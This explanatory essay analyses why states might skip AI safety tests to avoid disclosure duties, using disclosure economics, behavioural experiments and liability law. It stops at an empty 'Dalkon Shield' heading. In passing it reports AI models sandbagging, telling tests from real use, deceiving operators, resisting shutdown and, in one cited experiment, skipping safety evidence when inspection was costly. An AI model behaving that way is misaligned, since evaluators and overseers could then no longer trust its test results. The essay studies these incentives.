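# Strategic ignorance by states that decline to run AI safety tests

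## What does it mean for a state to choose not to know?

Governments and companies test AI systems to find out whether the systems can do dangerous things or tend to misbehave. If a test finds a problem, the state may not be able to keep the result secret. A court or legislature may demand it, a foreign intelligence service may steal it, an employee may leak it, or a treaty may require the state to report it. A state that foresees this may prefer not to run the test. Economists and psychologists call this pattern strategic ignorance, and they have studied it in companies and laboratory volunteers. No comparable body of evidence exists on states and AI, so anyone making claims about states has to infer them from similar cases.

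Suppose a defence ministry wants to give its cyber unit a new AI model. It has the staff, computers and access to test the model first, which would take six weeks. But its lawyers point out that the government has signed an agreement to report serious findings to the other signatories. If the test shows that the model misleads its operators, allies will hear of it, members of parliament will ask who approved the purchase, and a rival will learn where the ministry is weak. If nobody runs the test, there is nothing to report, so the ministry cancels it and deploys the model.

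### What a safety test looks for

A safety test, or safety evaluation, is a planned attempt to find out whether an AI system can do dangerous things or tends to misbehave. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between these two questions. A test for dangerous capability might set a model to find and exploit flaws in software, or check whether it can give usable instructions for building a biological weapon. A test for misbehaviour examines what the model is inclined to do with its abilities, such as whether it resists being shut down or pursues goals that nobody gave it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers now also check whether a model secretly works against their intentions.

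An adverse result is one that makes the system, or the state responsible for it, look more dangerous than others had assumed. Capability tests and misbehaviour tests can both produce adverse results, but a military will view them differently. If the model can break into well-defended networks, neighbouring states will be alarmed, but the cyber unit may see that ability as the reason to buy it. A model that deceives its own operators is bad news for everyone, including the cyber unit. A ministry would therefore probably be keener on capability tests than on misbehaviour tests, though this is a guess from incentives.

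What a state has to fear from a test also depends on whether it uses or develops the model, regulates it, or is testing another country's model. The ministry in the example is a user (it could equally be the developer), so a bad result counts against its own project. A regulator tests models that companies sell, or orders the companies to test them. A bad result hurts the company first, but it may also force the regulator to act against a national favourite, or show that an earlier approval was a mistake. A state that tests other countries' models has the least to fear, because bad news about a rival's model is usually welcome. It has more to fear if its own agencies already use the foreign model.

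### Four things that look the same from outside

Strategic ignorance means not acquiring information one could afford to acquire, because of the trouble that would follow from knowing it rather than the price of the test. An outsider can't see that motive. They can see only that the ministry has published no adverse result, which has at least four other possible explanations.

One possibility is concealment, in which the ministry ran the test in March, found that the model misled its operators, and locked the report in a safe. Evidence of a hidden test could include computing logs, contractors' invoices, staff who remember the work, or a sudden unexplained restriction on how the unit may use the model. People conceal more when they expect nobody to check. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes an experiment in which readers of a German newspaper divided either 1,000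 or 3,000 euros with a stranger. When the stranger could not see which sum was being divided, 7.6% of those dividing the larger sum gave exactly 500 euros, which would have been a fair half of the smaller sum, compared with 2.6% when the stranger could see it.

Some states don't test because they can't, which is more innocent than choosing not to. A small state may rent a foreign model over the internet and have no specialists who could probe it. Even skilled outsiders are at a disadvantage because, as Shevlane and colleagues note, a developer's own researchers have deeper access to a model than customers do. A state could support this explanation with budgets, staff lists and refused requests for access. A better check is whether it accepts an outside tester's offer to do the work for free. An outside tester is a body that neither the developer nor the developer's government controls. A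 state that only lacked the means has a reason to accept. Refusal doesn't prove bad faith, because a ministry may have real secrets to protect, but it does rule out inability as the explanation.

A state can also choose not to know by running a test designed to find nothing. For example, a ministry might spend an afternoon asking a model whether it would ever deceive its operators, write down "no", and issue a certificate. A competent tester could repeat the test with stronger methods and compare the results, but the comparison can mislead because a model may underperform on purpose (sandbagging), which *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats as a central problem for testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that, in experiments, leading models are starting to distinguish tests from real use. A clean result that is later overturned may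 therefore mean that the model fooled an honest tester. Better evidence of deliberate ignorance is how the ministry chose the test, including whether its own staff asked for a harder one and who turned them down.

The hardest case to distinguish from strategic ignorance is an honest judgment that the test is not worth its cost. Suppose the ministry wants the model only to translate spare-parts manuals on an isolated network, and no plausible result would change the decision. As with strategic ignorance, the ministry could test and doesn't. Telling the two apart requires varying the cost of the test separately from the consequences of knowing the result.

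*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested whether four AI models would inspect evidence about a system's safety before deciding whether to launch it. When inspecting lost them no points and created no duties, all four always did it. A 60-point deduction for inspecting, against a reward of 100 for a successful launch, cut the inspection rate to between 18% and 72%, depending on the model. Tafveez then removed the deduction but added a duty to fix any problems found, which could delay or cancel the launch. Two models still always inspected the evidence, but the rate fell to 40% for OpenAI's o3 and 90% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both rates mostly recovered when the duty no longer carried a threat of cancellation. The models were mainly avoiding the deduction and the lost launch, and much less the duty to fix problems.

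None of this is evidence about governments, but the same design can be applied to them. If a ministry starts running a test once someone else pays for it, it had been declining to save money. If the price stays the same and the ministry starts testing once its results are exempt from reporting, it had been avoiding the knowledge. Motives will often be mixed. The engineers may sincerely think the test is a waste of time, while the lawyers are relieved to have a reason not to run it.

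Spiekermann also gives a reason to care which explanation is true. On this view, there is an obligation to find out a fact when the evidence is easy to get and would lead a well-meaning person to act better. A state that avoided testing so as not to know the result has breached that obligation, but a state that couldn't test, or that sensibly judged the test pointless, has not.

### Why silence can work as cover

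A state would gain little by staying ignorant if everyone treated its silence as an admission. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently published a well-known argument for treating silence this way. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, set out its steps for firms that know the quality of their own products, and it applies equally well to states.

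In a simple hypothetical example, five states have each tested a military model, and everyone knows they have. The models score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 on a scale of danger. Outsiders know the five scores but not which state has which. If no state publishes, outsiders can only assume the average, 50, for each. The states with 10 and 30 look worse than they are, so they publish. The average among the remaining states is now 70, so the state with 50 publishes too. That leaves two states with an average of 80, so the one with 70 publishes. Outsiders can then infer that the last state has the 90. Economists call this process unraveling. It happens only if states can prove their results and lose almost nothing by publishing them.

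Unraveling also requires everyone to know that the states have results. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) argued that company managers can withhold information that would move the share price, such as earnings forecasts, because a manager may have no information, and one who has some can pretend to have none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that unraveling also fails in several later models when outsiders are unsure how much evidence someone holds and that person can't prove a lack of it. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) still lists this among the standard exceptions, along with the cost of disclosure.

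Suppose there are also five states that never tested. Their models are as likely to be a 10 as a 90, so a fair guess for each is 50. Outsiders can't tell these states from ones that tested and kept the results secret. The states with 10, 30 and 50 still publish. But if the states with 70 and 90 stay silent, they are grouped with the five untested states, and the average danger in that group is (5 × 50 + 70 + 90) / 7, or about 59. The state with 70 now prefers silence, and outsiders estimate the state with 90 at about 59 too. Silence hides less as testing becomes normal. With one untested state instead of five, the average for the silent group would be 70.

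On these numbers, however, a state that can hide bad results should still test. It publishes a 10, a 30 or a 50 and hides anything worse, and when it publishes nothing, outsiders assume a 59. On average they rate it at about 41, compared with 59 for a state that never tested. So Dye's exception alone explains concealment better than it explains not testing. Not testing becomes the better choice only when hidden results might come out anyway, or when a duty to report forbids hiding them.

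Unraveling often fails among real firms. *Strategic Disclosure and Signaling of Product Quality with Price Competition* (Janssen and Roy, 2011) collects examples from periods when no law required disclosure: hospitals did not publish their risk-adjusted death rates, schools did not report standardized test scores, and about half of a class of American health insurers did not release quality data through the body that accredits them. Many of these organisations presumably had the numbers, so Dye's exception can't be the only cause. Janssen and Roy argue that firms would rather let prices signal quality because that softens competition, and Hotz and Xiao show that even a good firm can lose from disclosure if it sets off a price war. Neither mechanism has an obvious counterpart among defence ministries, but ministries are habitually secretive. If a state never discusses its weapons, whether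 they work or not, outsiders can infer little from its silence about one AI model.

### People who decline to look

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) reports the best-known experiment on avoided information. One person chooses between two payments for themselves and an anonymous stranger. Option A gives the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, while option B gives each of them $5. When choosers could see both people's payments, 74% took B, giving up $1 so that the stranger would get $4 more.

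In a second version, the choosers still knew their own payoffs, but there was an even chance that the stranger's were swapped, in which case A was better for both. They could find out for free by clicking a button. Spiekermann reports that 44% didn't click, and 86% of those chose A. When the two people's interests conflicted, only 37% of choosers chose the fair option, half the share in the open version.

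Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people stayed ignorant just to avoid the effort of clicking. They replaced the button with two folders, one labelled for revealing the stranger's payoffs and one for not revealing them. Either choice took the same effort, and the experimenters could not know who had chosen what. Fair choices fell from 78% to 22%, and 53% of choosers opened the folder that kept them ignorant. The sample was only 54 students, including the receivers.

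*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about the consequences of their choices. When people could avoid this information, altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points rarer than when they were told the consequences. Linh Vu, the lead author, explained in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology how one can tell that some of this ignorance is deliberate. People who chose to look were 7 points more likely to act generously than people who were told without asking. If all the ignorance came from distraction or confusion, those who looked would be no more generous than those who were told.

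The effect varies more than those averages suggest. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviews 14 studies in which the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%. The share drops sharply when people have to choose actively whether to look, and drops further when they see the information by default. Some samples, including Norwegian ones, show no effect, and a sizable part of the ignorance may be mere inattention.

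The subjects in these experiments were all individuals, usually playing for a few dollars. A chooser in the original experiment would never meet the stranger and faced no inquiry afterwards, so ignorance mostly protected the chooser's own conscience or self-image, whereas the ministry is worried about allies, members of parliament and rivals. The experiments show that many people will turn down free information when it might oblige them to do something they'd rather not. This makes the ministry's behaviour easier to believe but doesn't show that it happens. It is unclear whether organisations are more or less prone to avoiding information than individuals. Spiekermann argues that convenient beliefs are easier to keep up in a group whose members share them, but a government also employs auditors and inspectors to look for such information, and the experiment had no one in that role.

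## When does a duty to disclose results make testing not worthwhile?

A state that can hide bad results should usually test, but a duty to disclose whatever results it has prevents it from hiding them. Since the 1980s, economists have studied the effects of such duties using mathematical models of companies that sell products of uncertain quality. In most of these models, the duty makes testing less attractive. Whether it makes testing worse than not testing depends on how much more harshly people react to a proven fault than to a suspected one.

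### Four models of firms that may keep quiet

In the earliest of the four main models, from *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984), testing is free. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) explains that all firms in this model test and disclose, even when no law requires it. A silent firm can't blame the cost of a test, so customers assume it is hiding something, and unraveling follows. If the law requires firms to disclose their results and they obey, customers can believe that a silent firm has no results, and they have no reason to think its product is worse than average. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) credits Matthews and Postlewaite with the point that sellers may then avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can later make them disclose it.

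In *Voluntary disclosure*, Farrell (1985) assumed that testing costs money. Some firms then don't test, and a firm with a bad result can pretend to be one of them, just as Dye's company managers could. Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, had already calculated how much firms would hide in a related case, where every firm tests but some tests are inconclusive. If quality is spread evenly across a range and a quarter of tests are inconclusive, Golding's equation implies that firms hide the worst third of their conclusive results. Farrell added that firms might test less if the law made them disclose, but did not ask whether society would be better or worse off.

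Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers should have to disclose what they learn, because sellers who can keep quiet test too much. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, illustrate the problem with a house that may have water under its foundations. As an invented example, suppose a dry house is worth $100,000 and a wet one $40,000, both are equally likely, and half of all sellers have no way to get a survey. With no duty to disclose, the houses sold without a survey result include all the unsurveyed ones and those that surveyors found to be wet, and they sell for $60,000. A seller who gets a survey will receive $100,000 after good news and $60,000 after bad news, or $80,000 on average, compared with $60,000 without a survey. That seller would pay up to $20,000 for the survey, even though it does not improve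 the house.

Under a duty to disclose, the same seller receives $100,000 or $40,000 after a survey, an average of $70,000, which is also the price of an unsurveyed house. The seller therefore won't pay for a useless survey. If the survey is useful, for instance because a buyer could put an office block on dry ground, the average price rises by the value of that use. The seller then orders the survey exactly when it is worth more than it costs, so the duty reduces testing in Shavell's model too, but only by preventing wasteful surveys.

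This result depends on two assumptions, as Bar-Gill and Porat point out. The seller must have all the bargaining power, so that it gets the full value of the information, and must know no more than the buyer before the survey. Shavell also reached a different conclusion about buyers. A buyer, such as an oil company prospecting on farmland, may need to be free to keep its findings secret, or it will have no reason to look for anything useful.

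Polinsky and Shavell dropped the first assumption. In their model, a firm charges all its customers the same price, so customers who would have paid more keep part of the benefit. The firm therefore usually gains less from a test than society does, and tests too little when it has to disclose the results. The extra testing that firms do when they can withhold results may then be worthwhile.

### What knowledge is worth to a firm that must share it

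Each firm in Polinsky and Shavell's model sells a product that may harm its customers. The firm does not know how much harm the product does, but can pay to find out. If the law requires disclosure, customers will know whatever the firm knows. If the firm has not tested, they assume average harm. The value of a test to the firm is then

E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

where h is the harm, π(h) is the firm's profit when customers believe the harm is h, and E means the average over the possible values. The first term is the firm's expected profit if it tests and reports. The second is its profit if it stays ignorant and customers assume the average.

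A small example shows why this value is positive. Suppose a product is free to produce and, if harmless, would sell 10 units at a price of zero. Each dollar of price or expected harm reduces sales by one unit. The harm is equally likely to be $2 or $6.

- If the firm reports a harm of $2, its best price is $4. It sells 4 units and earns $16.
- If it reports a harm of $6, its best price is $2. It sells 2 units and earns $4.
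- If it doesn't test, customers assume a harm of $4. Its best price is $3, and it sells 3 units and earns $9.

Before the cost of the test, the firm earns $10 on average if it tests and $9 if it doesn't, so a test is worth $1. If it tested and sold 3 units whatever the result, at $5 each after a good result and $1 each after a bad one, it would still average $9. It does better by selling more of a safe product and less of a dangerous one. Polinsky and Shavell prove that this advantage holds generally in their model. A firm will therefore still test under a duty to disclose if the test is cheap enough, although fewer firms will test than if they could keep the results secret.

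With the same numbers, a test is worth more to a firm that can keep quiet about a bad result. Suppose half of all firms can't afford a test, and the rest test and stay silent if the harm is $6. Customers then put the harm of a silent firm's product at about $4.67, and a silent firm earns $7.11. A firm that tests earns either $16 or $7.11, which averages $11.56, so the test is worth $4.44, compared with $1 under a duty to disclose. If the test costs $3, the firm will therefore run it only if it can keep quiet about a bad result.

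A reporting duty discourages testing in two ways. It lowers the earnings of a firm that tests from $11.56 to $10, because the firm can no longer hide bad results. It also raises the earnings of a firm that doesn't test from $7.11 to $9, because customers no longer suspect the firm of hiding something.

### When a right to silence helps the public

For any given level of knowledge among firms, disclosure is better for customers. The case for letting firms keep quiet is that they will learn more, and Polinsky and Shavell give one example in which this gain outweighs the benefit of disclosure and another in which it doesn't. In both examples, nine in ten customers value the product at 5 and the rest value it at 7. The harm is either 4 or 6, and a test costs half of the firms 0.2 and the other half 1.

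In the example that favours silence, the harm is 4 only a quarter of the time. Average harm is 5.5, so nine in ten customers avoid an untested product. Under a duty to disclose, a test is worth 0.175 to a firm, which is less than the cheapest test costs, so no firm tests. If firms can withhold results, a test is worth about 0.218, and the firms with cheap tests run them. The safer products then reach customers who would have avoided them. Average welfare, meaning the benefit to customers and firms minus the harm and the cost of testing, rises from 0.15 to 0.163.

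In the other example, the harm is 4 in four cases out of five. A test is worth more than 0.2 to a firm under either rule, so the same firms test whether or not they must disclose. Allowing silence therefore adds no knowledge and only lets firms with dangerous products sell them to people who would be better off without them. Average welfare falls from 0.79 to 0.70. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple general condition for which rule is better. *Mandatory vs. voluntary disclosure in the dynamic market for lemons* (Aghamolla and Matsuno, 2026) also finds that voluntary disclosure can leave society better off, but for a different reason, because its sellers hide past trades rather than test results.

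In Polinsky and Shavell's model, letting firms keep test results secret is beneficial only because firms then test more, and those that find their products are safe disclose it. This would serve supporters of an AI treaty poorly, since they presumably care most about bad results, which stay hidden. A published clean result might still help between states if it stopped a rival from building its own system out of fear.

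The model assumes, however, that a firm can't make its product safer after testing it. Allowing for repairs strengthens the case for letting the tester stay silent. A ministry that finds that its AI system deceives its operators can retrain the system or take it out of service, whether or not it tells anyone. Bar-Gill and Porat find that voluntary disclosure becomes more attractive when the seller can improve the property before the sale. If only the buyer can make the repair, a hidden result is much less useful, although a wary buyer may treat the whole house for termites because the seller hasn't mentioned them. The equivalent for AI would be several allies running the same system, where a ministry that fixes its own copy and keeps quiet leaves the others with the fault.

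### How the reaction to a proven fault changes the answer

Suppose rivals think there is a 30% chance that a state's model has a serious fault. If the state tests and has to report the result, their estimate will move to either 0% or 100%, but if 30% was a fair estimate, the average over the possible results is still 30%. So if rivals react in proportion to their estimate, the state can expect the same reaction on average whether it tests or not. Disclosure by itself then gives the state no reason to test or to avoid testing, and it can decide by comparing the cost of the test with the use it can make of the result. The house seller with a duty to disclose was in the same position, and could expect $70,000 with or without a test.

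In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm that must disclose its test results still has something to gain from testing. It adjusts its price and output to the result, so good news raises its profit by more than equally large bad news lowers it. In their example, profit rises by $7 when the harm turns out to be $2 less than average, and falls by only $5 when it is $2 more.

The opposite happens if the reaction becomes much harsher once a fault is proved. A suspected 30% chance of a fault might bring a state some awkward questions, while proof brings sanctions, an inquiry and a cancelled contract. Testing then exposes the state to a 30% chance of these penalties, which it would certainly avoid by staying ignorant. This lowers the calculated value of a test and can make it negative. Polinsky and Shavell don't consider this case, but it follows from the same arithmetic.

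We have reasons to expect such jumps in politics. Until somebody produces a report, a minister can say there is no evidence of a problem. Courts and treaty bodies generally need a finding before they can act, and journalists can write more easily about a failed test than about an untested AI model. Some reactions could jump the other way. For example, an alliance might share its best technology only with states that could show a clean result, which would give states a reason to test. We can't determine from the models which kind of jump is larger.

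### A ministry under a reporting duty

An invented example shows how these forces combine. Suppose 100 states each have a military AI model, and each model has a 30% chance of a serious fault. Fifty of the states can't test their models, and rivals can't tell which fifty. The others can run a test that is always right, but running it lowers the state's payoff by 2, in arbitrary units. Finding a fault raises the payoff by 20, because the state can repair it before it does damage. A state also loses 100 times the probability that rivals assign to its model having a fault, plus another 40 if that probability is above one half.

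With no reporting duty, all 50 states that can test do so. On average, 35 find no fault and publish, while 15 find a fault and stay silent. The 50 states that couldn't test are also silent, and 15 of them have faulty models. Rivals therefore put the chance that a silent state has a faulty model at 30 out of 65, or 0.46. This is just under one half, so the extra penalty doesn't apply, and a state loses 46.15 by staying silent.

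If a ministry tests, it therefore has a 30% chance of losing 46.15 through its rivals' opinion and otherwise loses nothing that way, for an average loss of 13.85. Adding 2 for the test and subtracting 6 for the 30% chance of a repair worth 20 gives an expected loss of 9.85, compared with a loss of 46.15 if it doesn't test.

Now suppose that the state joins a treaty with a reporting duty that everyone obeys. Rivals can infer from silence only that a state hasn't tested, so they go back to assuming a 30% chance of a fault, and the state loses 30 by staying silent. If the ministry tests, it has a 30% chance of having to report a fault and losing 140, which is an average loss of 42. After adding the cost of the test and subtracting the value of repairs, it expects to lose 38, which is more than the 30 it would lose by not testing.

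| Expected loss | May keep quiet | Must report |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry tests | 9.85 | 38 |
| Ministry doesn't test | 46.15 | 30 |

The ministry stops testing, and so do the other capable states. The treaty therefore eliminates the 35 published results and 15 privately repaired faults that the world had without it. Polinsky and Shavell warn that a disclosure law for firms can fail in the same way, by leaving them with nothing to disclose. The states that can't test are better off, however, because they now lose 30 instead of 46.15 when they stay silent. They would have a selfish reason to support the treaty.

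As with firms, the duty to disclose has two effects. It raises the expected loss from testing by about 28, because the ministry can no longer hide a fault. It also lowers the loss from not testing by about 16, because silence no longer suggests that the ministry is hiding one. Neither effect alone would have stopped the ministry from testing.

The ministry declines to test because of the extra penalty of 40. Without it, the ministry would expect to lose 30 because of its rivals' opinion whether it tested or not, and it would test because the expected repairs are worth 6 and the test costs 2, a net gain of 4. The ministry has a 30% chance of incurring the extra penalty, so testing stops being worthwhile when the penalty exceeds 4 ÷ 0.3, or 13.3. At a penalty of 10, the ministry tests because it expects to lose 29 by testing and 30 by not testing. At 15, it doesn't test because it expects to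 lose 30.5 by testing. More valuable repairs raise the threshold. If the penalty stays at 40, the ministry will test only if repairing each fault it finds is worth more than 46.7.

### What the example assumes

Some of the assumptions make testing look less worthwhile. One is that rivals react to the discovery of a fault but give no credit for its repair. If the ministry could prove that it had fixed the model, it might avoid most of the 140. Another is that the treaty contains no testing duty, so the ministry is free not to test. Polinsky and Shavell make the same assumption about firms. In the journal version of *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010), they say that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require disclosure, because the disclosure duty could then do no harm. They doubt that regulators know enough to do this. For instance,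 American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one.

It is also a strong assumption that every state obeys the duty and that everyone knows this. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the authorities can sometimes find out whether a firm has results, but that a private auditor could not certify that it has none. They admit that these assumptions are in tension, and reply that a government can compel people to testify under oath. A treaty body would rarely have that power over a foreign defence ministry. If rivals suspect that some silent states are cheating, the loss from silence will exceed 30, and a ministry willing to cheat will find testing more attractive. Stricter enforcement could reduce cheating, but *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) finds that it can also discourage firms from looking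 for information.

The ministry's decision also depends on the assumed 30% chance of a fault. Suppose the chance is 60%, and rivals know it. That is already above the threshold of one half without a test, so under the reporting duty the ministry loses 100 by not testing. Testing gives it a 40% chance of a clean result and an expected loss of 74, so it tests. With the other numbers unchanged, the ministry tests only when the chance of a fault is above one half. The duty therefore deters states that have a good reputation to lose, whereas a state whose model rivals already presume faulty has more to gain than to lose by testing.

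The second is that the ministry knows no more than its rivals before it tests. But engineers who have worked with a model for months often have a hunch about it. Suppose that 25 of the 50 capable ministries have reason to put the chance of a fault at 10%, and the other 25 have seen enough odd behaviour to put it at 50%. The average is still 30%, and rivals can't tell the two groups apart. Under the reporting duty, a confident ministry expects to lose 14 by testing, and a worried one 62. If only the confident ministries test, rivals put the chance of a fault in a silent state at about 37%, so a ministry loses about 37 by staying silent. That is more than a confident ministry expects to lose by testing and less than a worried one does, so only the confident ministries test.

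Polinsky and Shavell note that customers will think worse of a firm that chooses not to test if firms have suspicions of this kind. Such distrust would be justified in this example, but it is too weak to change the worried ministries' minds, because outsiders can't tell them apart from the 50 states that can't test. Bar-Gill and Porat find the same pattern among house sellers who must disclose. Owners who expect good news order a survey so that buyers won't confuse their houses with worse ones, while those who expect bad news avoid one so that buyers will take their houses for better ones.

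If states could keep their results private, all 50 capable ministries would test, and on average they would find 15 faults in total. Under the reporting duty, only the 25 confident ministries test, and they find two or three. The other 25 don't test, so they miss the remaining twelve or thirteen faults, which are in the models their own engineers were worried about.

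## Do liability rules lead companies to test less?

The ministries in that example are invented, but American manufacturers have faced a similar choice for decades. A company that studies whether its product causes cancer may learn that it does, and people who used the product can then cite the study when they sue. Legal scholars have argued since at least the 1990s that this risk leads companies to do less research. They have a convincing account of the incentives and some damning company documents, but they haven't shown how much of the missing research is due to liability law.

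### Why ignorance can protect a manufacturer

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, starts from a rule of American common law, the law judges build up case by case. Someone who sues a manufacturer over an illness must show that the product more likely than not caused it. Courts disagree about which kinds of science to accept, but all want some research showing that the product can cause that kind of illness.

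The manufacturer knows its product best and is in the best position to study it. A worker who develops cancer decades after handling a solvent has neither the money nor the time to do the research, and government laboratories can't do enough of it. By 1987 they had run animal cancer tests on 308 of the 594 chemicals that agencies had nominated, and each study took roughly six to eight years. If the manufacturer doesn't study its product, usually nobody does, and most victims then have no case.

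If the manufacturer does the research and finds a danger, it has produced the evidence that victims lacked. Some courts let it defend itself by showing that its testing matched the best science of the time. Others reject this defence, and plaintiffs usually choose where to sue. A company whose testing falls slightly short of the standard loses the defence and still has the adverse results in its files. Wagner concludes that manufacturers of potentially toxic products will rationally choose not to know.

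American courts recognise a duty to test, but the duty can have little effect. To enforce it, a victim must still prove that the product caused their illness, and they can't because the test was never run.

The argument applies only to slow harm that is hard to trace. If a ladder collapses, the person standing on it doesn't need the manufacturer's research to know what happened. A few slow diseases, such as asbestosis, are also easy to trace to their cause.

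Wagner separates ignorance that a company could remove by testing from ignorance that it couldn't. Scientists would have to dose three million animals and compare them with three million others to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. Nobody will run that experiment, and feeding suspected poisons to people would be unethical, so some doubt will remain however much a company spends. Other doubts persist only because nobody has run a basic test, even though one or two laboratory tests can be enough for a first screening. Only this second kind of doubt can be a sign of strategic ignorance.

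Wagner states that over 80% of the chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research. The figure comes from a 1984 study by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, which estimated that 48,523 chemicals were on the market outside regulated groups such as drugs and pesticides. The study's estimates ranged from 76% to 82%, depending on production volume. The share with no information was much lower in groups that generally needed tests and official approval before sale, at 25% for drug ingredients and 38% for pesticide ingredients.

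### A reporting duty without a testing duty

A bad result can also lead regulators to act against a company. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) argues that American environmental law mostly fails to require companies to assess the harm they may be doing, and then penalises those that assess it voluntarily with extra regulation.

In the 1980s and 1990s, for example, the Toxic Substances Control Act required a manufacturer to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of a new chemical and hand over any safety test results it had, but did not require it to run tests. Wagner explained in the 1997 article that a company that volunteered a bad result could expect a demand for more tests or long proceedings over whether to restrict the chemical. If a company had no results, the agency looked at whether the chemical's structure resembled that of a known poison. The EPA could order tests only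 after making formal findings about risk or exposure, and up to 1983 it had done so for 4% of new chemicals.

A 1983 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that about 17% of the notices contained safety information on long-term effects. These rules are a real counterpart to the invented treaty in the last section, and the outcome looks similar. But without a comparison group, nobody knows how many manufacturers would have tested if they could have kept the results secret, and a company might sensibly decline to spend much on testing a chemical that may never sell. Wagner claims only that disclosure rules, at the very least, did not encourage research on most potentially toxic products.

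A company that stays ignorant still has to worry about what others find out. *Commons Ignorance* describes firms that spend money discrediting public research on the harm they do. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2022) adds that controlling the science is sometimes cheaper than giving up a profitable but harmful activity. It also proposes that liability law should make companies investigate what they have deliberately left unknown, as well as disclose what they know.

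### What the chance of being found out does to the decision

In *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution*, Dana (2010) built a mathematical model of the decision to test. The example is a company selling a wrinkle cream that contains nanoparticles, engineered particles so small that they may pass through the body's protective barriers.

Two variables matter most. The first is the chance that somebody will trace harm to the cream without the company's own research, which rises with public research spending and with labelling rules that tell people what they are using, and falls if courts are strict about scientific evidence. The second is how far liability depends on what the company knew. The rules can range from making it pay only for harm it knew about to making it pay for all the harm it causes, even if nobody could have foreseen it. Most American courts take a position in between,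 and make a company pay for harm it should have known about. Dana expresses this second variable as a number from 0 to 1, the share of the damage that the company can expect to pay for.

Suppose the cream is already on sale, and a test that costs almost nothing would be almost certain to reveal any harm. If the company runs the test and finds harm, it withdraws the cream and owes $3 million to people who have already used it. If it doesn't test, it keeps selling the cream until it becomes obsolete, and its potential liability grows to $400 million. But the chance that outsiders will ever trace the harm is only 0.7%, so its expected liability is $2.8 million, which is $200,000 less than if it had tested. If courts would make the company pay for all the damage, its decision not to test causes users an extra $397 million of harm.

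This holds even if the company doesn't believe its cream is harmful. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance that it is, both expected costs shrink to a tenth, and ignorance is still cheaper.

With these numbers, a free test saves the company money once the chance of outside detection exceeds 0.75%. At 5%, not testing would cost the company $20 million on average, compared with $3 million if it tests, so it would pay up to $17 million for the test. If it expected to pay for only half the damage, the test would be worth half as much to it. If courts required actual knowledge for liability, the test would be worth nothing, because an ignorant company would never have to pay. Dana's formulas leave out the profit a company loses when it withdraws a product, and including it would make ignorance even more attractive.

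In Dana's model, the threat of lawsuits can discourage a company from testing only once people have used the cream and could sue over that past use. Before the cream goes on sale, nobody has used it and nobody can sue, so a company that finds a problem can cancel the launch and owe nothing. A test at that stage may still be worth little if detection is unlikely. Dana proposes giving companies that test some protection from lawsuits.

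### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it was careless. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) compared how such rules affect the decision to learn about a danger. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises the result that strict liability leads people to acquire the amount of information that is best for society, while the effect of negligence depends on the details of the rule.

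In an invented example, a machine has a 20% chance of a flaw that will cause $100,000 of harm unless the maker fits a $60,000 guard. A test for the flaw costs $3,000. Without the test, even a careful maker wouldn't fit the guard, because it would prevent only $20,000 of harm on average. A maker that tests fits the guard only if it finds the flaw, so it spends an average of $12,000 on the guard, or $15,000 including the test.

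| Average cost to the maker | Doesn't test | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Negligence, judged by what the maker knew | $0 | $15,000 |
| Negligence, judged by what it should have known | $20,000 | $15,000 |

Under strict liability, the maker tests because it will have to pay for the harm if it does nothing. If courts judge carelessness by what the maker actually knew, it has no reason to test, because it acted reasonably given its ignorance and owes nothing. It would turn down even a free test, since finding the flaw would oblige it to buy the guard. Wagner cites Shavell for the conclusion that a company may refuse information under such a rule, no matter how cheap it is. A court can prevent this by judging the maker on what it should have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. The test costs $3,000 and saves $8,000 on average, so skipping it is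 careless, and the maker has to pay for the harm that follows.

Wagner objects that Shavell's favourable result for strict liability assumes that victims can get evidence from somewhere other than the company. If only one victim in ten can prove what caused the injury, the maker's average cost if it doesn't test falls from $20,000 to $2,000, and it stops testing under all three rules. In this example, strict liability makes the test worthwhile only if victims can prove the cause more than 75% of the time.

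Insurance can also weaken the incentive to test. An insurer charges a company that doesn't know its risk a premium based on the average risk. If the company learns its own risk, its premium may go up or down. A cautious company may dislike this gamble more than it values knowing which precautions to take. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that when insurance is available, information can have negative value for the person who would acquire it, under both strict liability and negligence. They find this even though their model assumes that information is free and that courts make no mistakes.

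### The Dalkon Shield

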